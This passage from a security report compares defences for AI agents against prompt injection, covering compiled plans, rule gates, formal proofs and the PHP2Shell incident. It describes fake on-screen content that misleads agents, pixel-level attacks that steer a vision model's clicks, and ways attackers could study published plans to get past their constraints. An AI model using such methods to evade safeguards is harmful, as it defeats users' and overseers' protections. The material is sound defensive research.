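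3. While the program runs, a vision model reports what is on the screen in a format fixed in advance. If it can't find the information, it has to report that instead of guessing.
4. Ordinary code chooses the branch and puts its constraints into force, together with those of any branch around it. Permissions end when the program leaves the branch.
5. Two checkpoints compare every outgoing web request and tool call with the constraints in force, and block any that don't fit.

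In the water-filter program, the first branch would have a $50 price limit. The false price tag might still send the program into that branch, but if the shop's order form includes the price, the outgoing request contains $80 and the checkpoint blocks it. If the form contains only an item number, the checkpoint has no price to compare with the limit, and COBRA can't reliably enforce it.

COBRA blocked every attack in STEER-Bench and completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as the agent with a fixed plan and no constraints. When the researchers switched off the protection each attack was meant to test, 87.6% of the attacks succeeded, so the protections do block attacks that would otherwise work.

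The comparison with other agents needs some care because the zero comes from 199 attack cases, whereas the 94.4% and 89.5% come from the 74 cases that the other agents could run. STEER-Bench also counts an attack as successful when the harmful action violates the constraints that apply at that point, so a harmful action that stayed within a badly chosen constraint might not count. This scoring favors a system built to enforce constraints, much as the score in Deep and colleagues' test favored their filter.

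Tests on other benchmarks show COBRA's limits. COBRA needs an approved description of a website to limit individual operations there, and few websites publish one. Without a description, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On the WASP benchmark, 14 attacks misused a site the agent was supposed to visit. All of them succeeded when COBRA had no descriptions, and it blocked all of them when it did. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of a comment that the agent had permission to post, which constraints could not evaluate. A tool can draft site descriptions automatically, but its drafts covered every operation needed for only 18 of 25 tasks on one benchmark and 18 of 26 on another, so people would still have to complete and check them.

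COBRA can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The 97% figure doesn't show this because it compares COBRA with another agent that plans without seeing the screen. On 361 ordinary computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as a standard agent and 38.8% when it filled both model roles in COBRA, where the planner has to guess what will be on the screen. The best result for a small vision model was an improvement, with UI-TARS completing 23.5% of the tasks alone and 36.8% with GPT-5 planning for it in COBRA.

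### If everyone runs the same published plan

COBRA follows Kerckhoffs's principle only in part. It assumes that the attacker knows how the system works but can't inspect the plan or adapt an attack to it. Its security therefore depends partly on keeping the plan secret, like a key. This is reasonable for an agent that writes a new plan for every request, but not for the business workflows in *Compiled AI*, which reuse one program. Someone might publish that program for review, or a former employee might take a copy.

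STEER-Bench doesn't test attackers who have the plan, but an earlier experiment gives some idea of what would happen. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The notice fooled the agent whenever the plan looked for cookie notices in the way they expected. Some fresh plans searched only for buttons, and the attack failed against them because advertisers couldn't add a real button to that type of advertisement. The variation between plans protected some users by luck. An attacker who had read the plan would have known in advance whether the fake notice would work.

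Attackers can sometimes predict a plan without stealing it. Foerster and colleagues gave their planner instructions for routine steps such as closing cookie notices, so those steps look alike in many plans. Three of the nine planning models they tested also wrote very similar plans each time they were given the same task. An attacker with access to the same model and instructions could generate sample plans in private and prepare for the most common ones.

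How much a copy of the plan helps an attacker depends on the harm they want to do. One misreading can be enough to send the agent to a malicious site. To redirect a bank transfer, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a transfer and at least two misreadings that agree with each other, such as misreadings of the recipient and the confirmation button. If the planner has three equally likely ways to write each of those two steps, an attack that fits only one combination will work on one in nine newly generated plans, on average. If every customer runs the same plan and the attacker can read it, they can prepare for the right combination.

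Publishing a plan would let attackers look for constraints that the planner forgot, though they couldn't add actions to the plan and complete constraints would still hold. Suppose one plan in twenty is missing a constraint. When the agent writes a new plan for every request, the attacker doesn't know which requests are vulnerable and will mostly fail. But an attacker who can read 100 published workflows can expect to find five vulnerable ones and attack only those. Each of the five will stay vulnerable in every transaction until its owner repairs it.

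The attacker must still fool the vision model, but may be able to practice that offline too. In another experiment, Foerster and colleagues adjusted the pixels of an advertisement over 2,000 steps until UI-TARS clicked a link of their choice and gave a plausible reason for it. This was possible because anyone can download UI-TARS. COBRA's main tests use the same version of the model. With a published plan and a downloadable vision model, an attacker could rehearse nearly the whole attack without contacting the live system, so an owner who publishes the plan has a good reason to keep the vision model on a server.

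Reuse also helps defenders. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 213 lines, and nobody will read that much code for every request, but a company can justify having several people study one plan that will handle a million transactions. Software can help them. *Comment and Control* (2026) describes a program that analyzes workflow files to check whether an outsider's input can reach an AI agent. Its purpose there is to find attacks, but an owner could run the same kind of analysis on a plan before publishing it. The owner can also leave each customer's details out of the published plan. In the water-filter example, the $50 limit comes from the user's request, so an attacker who has the plan still doesn't know the limit.

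### Comparing the attack surfaces

The table compares the main designs from an attacker's point of view. Its fourth column assumes the attacker has already found an input that works. A fixed check will keep passing that input in the same circumstances, but a sampled model may not, as the Best-of-N tests showed. Live models have less of an advantage in the last column, because many companies use the same few models.

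| Design | What an attacker can copy | What they must try on the live system | How certain an attack is once found | Who shares the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen classifier, such as PIGuard | The whole filter, if anyone can download it | Whether the text also persuades the agent | Certain to pass the filter, but the agent may ignore it | Everyone with the same version |
| Exact-match filter on replies | The code, but not the secrets | Whether the model will disguise its answer | Certain to pass the filter if the model cooperates | Everyone who relies on exact matching |
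| Rules on where values come from, as in ROPE and CaMeL | The rules and the code that checks them | What the user's request and records contain | Certain to pass while the rule and records stay the same | Everyone with the same rule, or one user if the mistake is in a rule for a single task |
| New plan for each task | The design, and sample plans from the same model | Which plan the agent has chosen, and whether its vision model misreads the screen | Depends on the plan | Many users for routine steps, few for unusual ones |
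| Reused and published plan | The program, its branches and its constraints | Whether the vision model misreads the screen, unless the attacker has that model too | High, and close to certain with an exact copy of the vision model | Every user of the plan |
| Live model judge on a server | Its instructions, if published, and similar open models | The judge's decisions | Uncertain if the judge samples its answers or its provider updates it | Every customer of the same judge, and perhaps users of similar models |

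## Whether defenders can find and repair the flaws first

The owner of a fixed safeguard can search it for flaws for as long as they like before release, while no one else has a copy. A flaw they repair stays repaired unless someone changes the code again. But an attacker who later gets a copy needs to find only one flaw that the owner missed.

### How thorough the owner has to be

Suppose a safeguard has *M* flaws. The owner finds and repairs each one before release with probability *d*, and an attacker with a copy would find each one with probability *a*. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the owner misses a particular flaw and the attacker finds it is *a*(1 − *d*). The attacker then finds at least one surviving flaw with probability

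1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^*M*

With 20 flaws, this gives:

| Share of flaws the owner finds | Flaws left on average | Attacker who finds half of them succeeds | Attacker who finds all of them succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 2 | 64% | 88% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 10% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 1% | 2% |

An owner who finds 90% of the flaws will still usually lose. Finding the last few percent matters more than the attacker's skill, since even a perfect attacker succeeds only 18% of the time against an owner who finds 99% of the flaws. The number of flaws also matters a great deal. With 1,000 flaws instead of 20, the attacker's 10% chance of success in the table rises to 99%. Searching first is therefore a good plan for a short set of payment rules, but not for a text filter with countless gaps.

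A second search with the same tool will mostly find the same flaws as the first. This makes it hard for defenders to get from finding 90% of the flaws to finding 99% by repeating a search, because the second search would have to catch 90% of what the first one missed.

Owners also don't know what share of the flaws they have found, but they can estimate it by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's flaws. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws, there are 15 in total, and the teams have missed one. The estimated total is too low if both teams tend to miss the same flaws, as they might if they use the same AI model.

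### When both sides use the same tools

Owners and attackers increasingly search with the same few AI models, so their searches aren't independent. Suppose ten of the 20 flaws are easy to find and ten are hard, and each side has a 95% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. The chance that the owner misses a given flaw and the attacker finds it is then 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, whether the flaw is easy or hard. This gives the attacker a 62% chance of finding at least one flaw the owner missed. If all 20 flaws were equally hard and each side still found half of them on average, that chance would be 99.7%.

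In general, the average of *a*(1 − *d*) over all the flaws is

*ā*(1 − *d̄*) − Cov(*a*, *d*)

where the bars mark averages and the covariance measures how far the flaws that are easy for one side are also easy for the other. The more the searches overlap, the more of the attacker's effort goes into flaws that the owner has already repaired.

The overlap helps the owner only if the owner searches first. If the owner releases the safeguard without searching, the attacker's tool will find the easy flaws while they are still open. An attacker who later gets a better model may find the hard ones too. In the example, if a new model raises the attacker's chance of finding each hard flaw from 5% to 95%, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. The owner therefore has to search again whenever a better model appears, ideally before attackers can use it.

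A recent case suggests that such overlap happens. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security company Calif separately reported the same underlying flaw in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). Calif's researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an access program for vetted researchers, according to Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*. One coincidence is weak evidence, but we would expect it if both searches relied on similar models.

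### Checking rules that a model wrote

Yu and colleagues also ran the compiler that wrote the banking gate's rules on the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer. A language model went through each policy five times and proposed 79 rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. Ordinary code then compared each proposed rule with the list of available tools and the inputs they accept. This check found that 36.7% of the airline rules and 13.2% of the retail rules named real tools but had structural defects that kept them from working properly.

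| Defect | Airline | Retail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks the very tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the customer's approval just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on an input that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Requires a step that no available tool can perform | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool, with no way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

For example, the retailer's policy tells the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The rule blocked even the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool.

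Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. Most of the drop came from merging duplicates, since the model had read each policy five times. In a separate test without the checks, the compiler produced 14 airline rules and five retail rules, of which eight and three, respectively, could not work. A more capable model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

Most of these defects would frustrate customers without helping an attacker. One in the rules for a workplace-chat agent was more dangerous. A rule against unknown recipients applied to tools that had no "recipient" field, so it never blocked anything, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. A simple comparison of the rule with the tools' inputs revealed the problem, with no need to run an attack. After the compiler switched to a broader rule, none of the 105 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks, down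 from 57.1%.

Such checks can't show whether a rule means the same as the policy. To test that, Yu and colleagues wrote their own rules by hand and used them to judge what the agents had done. The retail agent broke the policy in 30.8% of its changes to orders and accounts without the gate and in 6.9% with it. More than half of the remaining violations involved two parts of the policy missing from the compiled rules, one about where refunds may go and the other about exchanging an item for itself.

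The handwritten rules had initially missed violations of those two parts as well. Yu and colleagues noticed this only when another language model reviewed a sample of the agents' actions, and the measured violation rate then rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. For the airline, both the compiled and the handwritten rules wrongly stopped passengers with basic economy tickets from changing cabins, so comparing the two sets could not reveal the mistake. People and models can also overlook the same flaws, so a low count of remaining flaws may only mean that no checker found the rest.

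Fixed rules make each check quick to repeat. The gate takes about three microseconds per decision, so its owner could run a billion test calls in under an hour and repeat them all after each repair.

### What a proof leaves for testers

An owner can go further and prove that a policy has certain properties. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues did this in *Tether* (2026) for coding agents that run commands on a computer. They wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved seven properties that hold for any sequence of actions the policy allows, however long. One of these is that data marked secret never reaches an outside server.

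Tether finds out what a command does by running it rather than by reading it. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the computer's files, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back any outgoing network traffic. If the policy allows what the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

Like CaMeL, Tether uses labels to track sensitive data. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the inventory's "sensitive" label has passed to the report. Copying the data through several temporary files wouldn't remove the label.

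In tests on recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of ordinary runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model as the judge, blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and 9.7% of the ordinary runs.

Sistla and colleagues counted a run as "in scope" only if they could replay it in full and Tether could follow every action. Tether can't follow programs that keep running in the background or changes inside a database, though it can block them entirely. It also can't recognize an attack whose harm lies in the content, such as malicious code that the agent writes into a file it has permission to edit. They estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require judging content in this way. They also used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so the perfect score doesn't show how well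 it would handle unfamiliar attacks.

The proofs cover the policy but not the software that works out what a command did. The team tested that software with randomly generated tasks and with an AI attacker told to get around it. These tests exposed several gaps, including one involving hard links, which give a single file more than one name. Over three versions, repairs cut the AI attacker's success rate from 40% to zero. That test had only ten tasks, and a stronger attacker might find more gaps. But each successful attack had a definite cause that programmers could remove, which is rarely true of a language model's mistakes. HACMS also combined proofs with testing by friendly attackers.

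A proof is also less useful if nobody has checked what it proves. In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) describe a system where a language model writes both the policy code and the formal requirements, and a verifier proves that the code meets them. They acknowledge that a person still has to confirm that the requirements match what the user wanted. No attacks succeeded against the finished system on their main benchmark. However, when they added its parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof step, so the benchmark doesn't show that the proof caught anything.

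Automatic checks can also pass a policy that is far too strict. When Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar rules on recorded runs of an agent that handles medical records, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The researchers were measuring how much of a written policy the rules enforced, not whether the agent could still do its job. They warn that developers may turn off protections this obstructive. An owner who searches only for missed attacks would not notice the problem before release.

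### When a flaw survives to release

PHP's emergency in October 2026 shows what can happen when millions of people run the same fixed code and someone finds a serious flaw in it, although PHP isn't an AI safeguard. Two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Both arose from the way PHP cleans up after a request is cut short, for instance when it runs out of memory.

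In 2024 one of PHP's developers noticed signs of the problem while working through the results of an outside audit. Work stalled because nobody had yet shown how to attack it and the possible repairs risked breaking existing software, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026). The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, later called this a structural failure. Calif began its own audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack within two weeks. The repair then took 71 days, even though the developers made it their top priority.

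In this case, the repair came about two years after the flaw was found, whereas the simple model above treats finding and repairing a flaw as one step. AI may lengthen such delays. @IT reports that PHP's security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports since July that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

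The developers planned to release the repair to everyone at once, but word got out early. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP brings the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
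| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly first sees a scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that contains the repair |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the repair to everyone |

More than 100 internet addresses had used such tools before the official release, but this was less serious than it sounds. Senders labelled about a third of the traffic Fastly recorded through midday on 22 October as defensive, and Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the attack programs circulating before the release didn't work. Chainguard's early release was probably the more serious mistake, because attackers could compare the old and new code to see what had changed.

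Britain's cyber security agency advised anyone who couldn't install the repair to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

The first confirmed successful attacks hit a researcher's decoy servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks from 30 October on Check Point security equipment, in which intruders installed backdoors and destructive software. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers also broke into a network affiliated with the US government. Still, about three weeks after the repair, ITPro reported millions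 of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though it noted that more might come to light.

The number may be low partly because attackers had to adapt the attack to each target. Hacktron, a security company, gave five AI models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a particular website setup. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six, but the other three, which anyone can download, failed. The test was small, but if it is representative, differences between servers gave their owners some time, though only until the downloadable models improve.

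The repair also left other flaws in PHP. On 19 November its developers fixed 18 more, seven of them critical. The security company Depthfirst had found at least one of the critical ones with AI. The developers said the new flaws required unusual settings, so the later searches may have been finding flaws that were harder to exploit.

### Getting the repair to every copy

A repair protects only the copies that receive it. Cybernews, citing the scanning company Censys, reports that more than half of the 50 million exposed servers still lacked PHP's repair four weeks after its release. That figure is uncertain because outside scans often misclassified both repaired and unrepaired servers, a security executive told ITPro. But the delay was clearly long. If half of the remaining servers received the repair every four weeks, about six million would still be vulnerable 12 weeks after the release.

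Many servers also ran versions that PHP no longer supported. The project offered a minimal repair for some of these and nothing for the oldest. The hosting company OVHcloud, which published *php2shell*, wrote its own repair for eight versions that had no official one. It then updated all 15 versions it offered, covering more than six million websites, and customers didn't have to do anything. Its firewall had been monitoring for attacks since before the official release.

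Similarly, the owner of an AI safeguard that runs on the owner's servers can change it for every customer at once. By contrast, Anthropic's repair to Claude Code's deny rules had to reach each user's computer. The continual updates that Vassilev recommends are therefore much more practical for a hosted safeguard. But a bad update also reaches everyone at once. OVHcloud tested its repairs and had them reviewed twice before installing them.

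A hosted safeguard with private code can also be repaired without helping attackers exploit the flaw. Publishing a repair for PHP showed attackers where the flaw was while millions of servers still had it. When a bank quietly corrects a rule on its own server, attackers have no old and new versions to compare and no unrepaired copies to attack.
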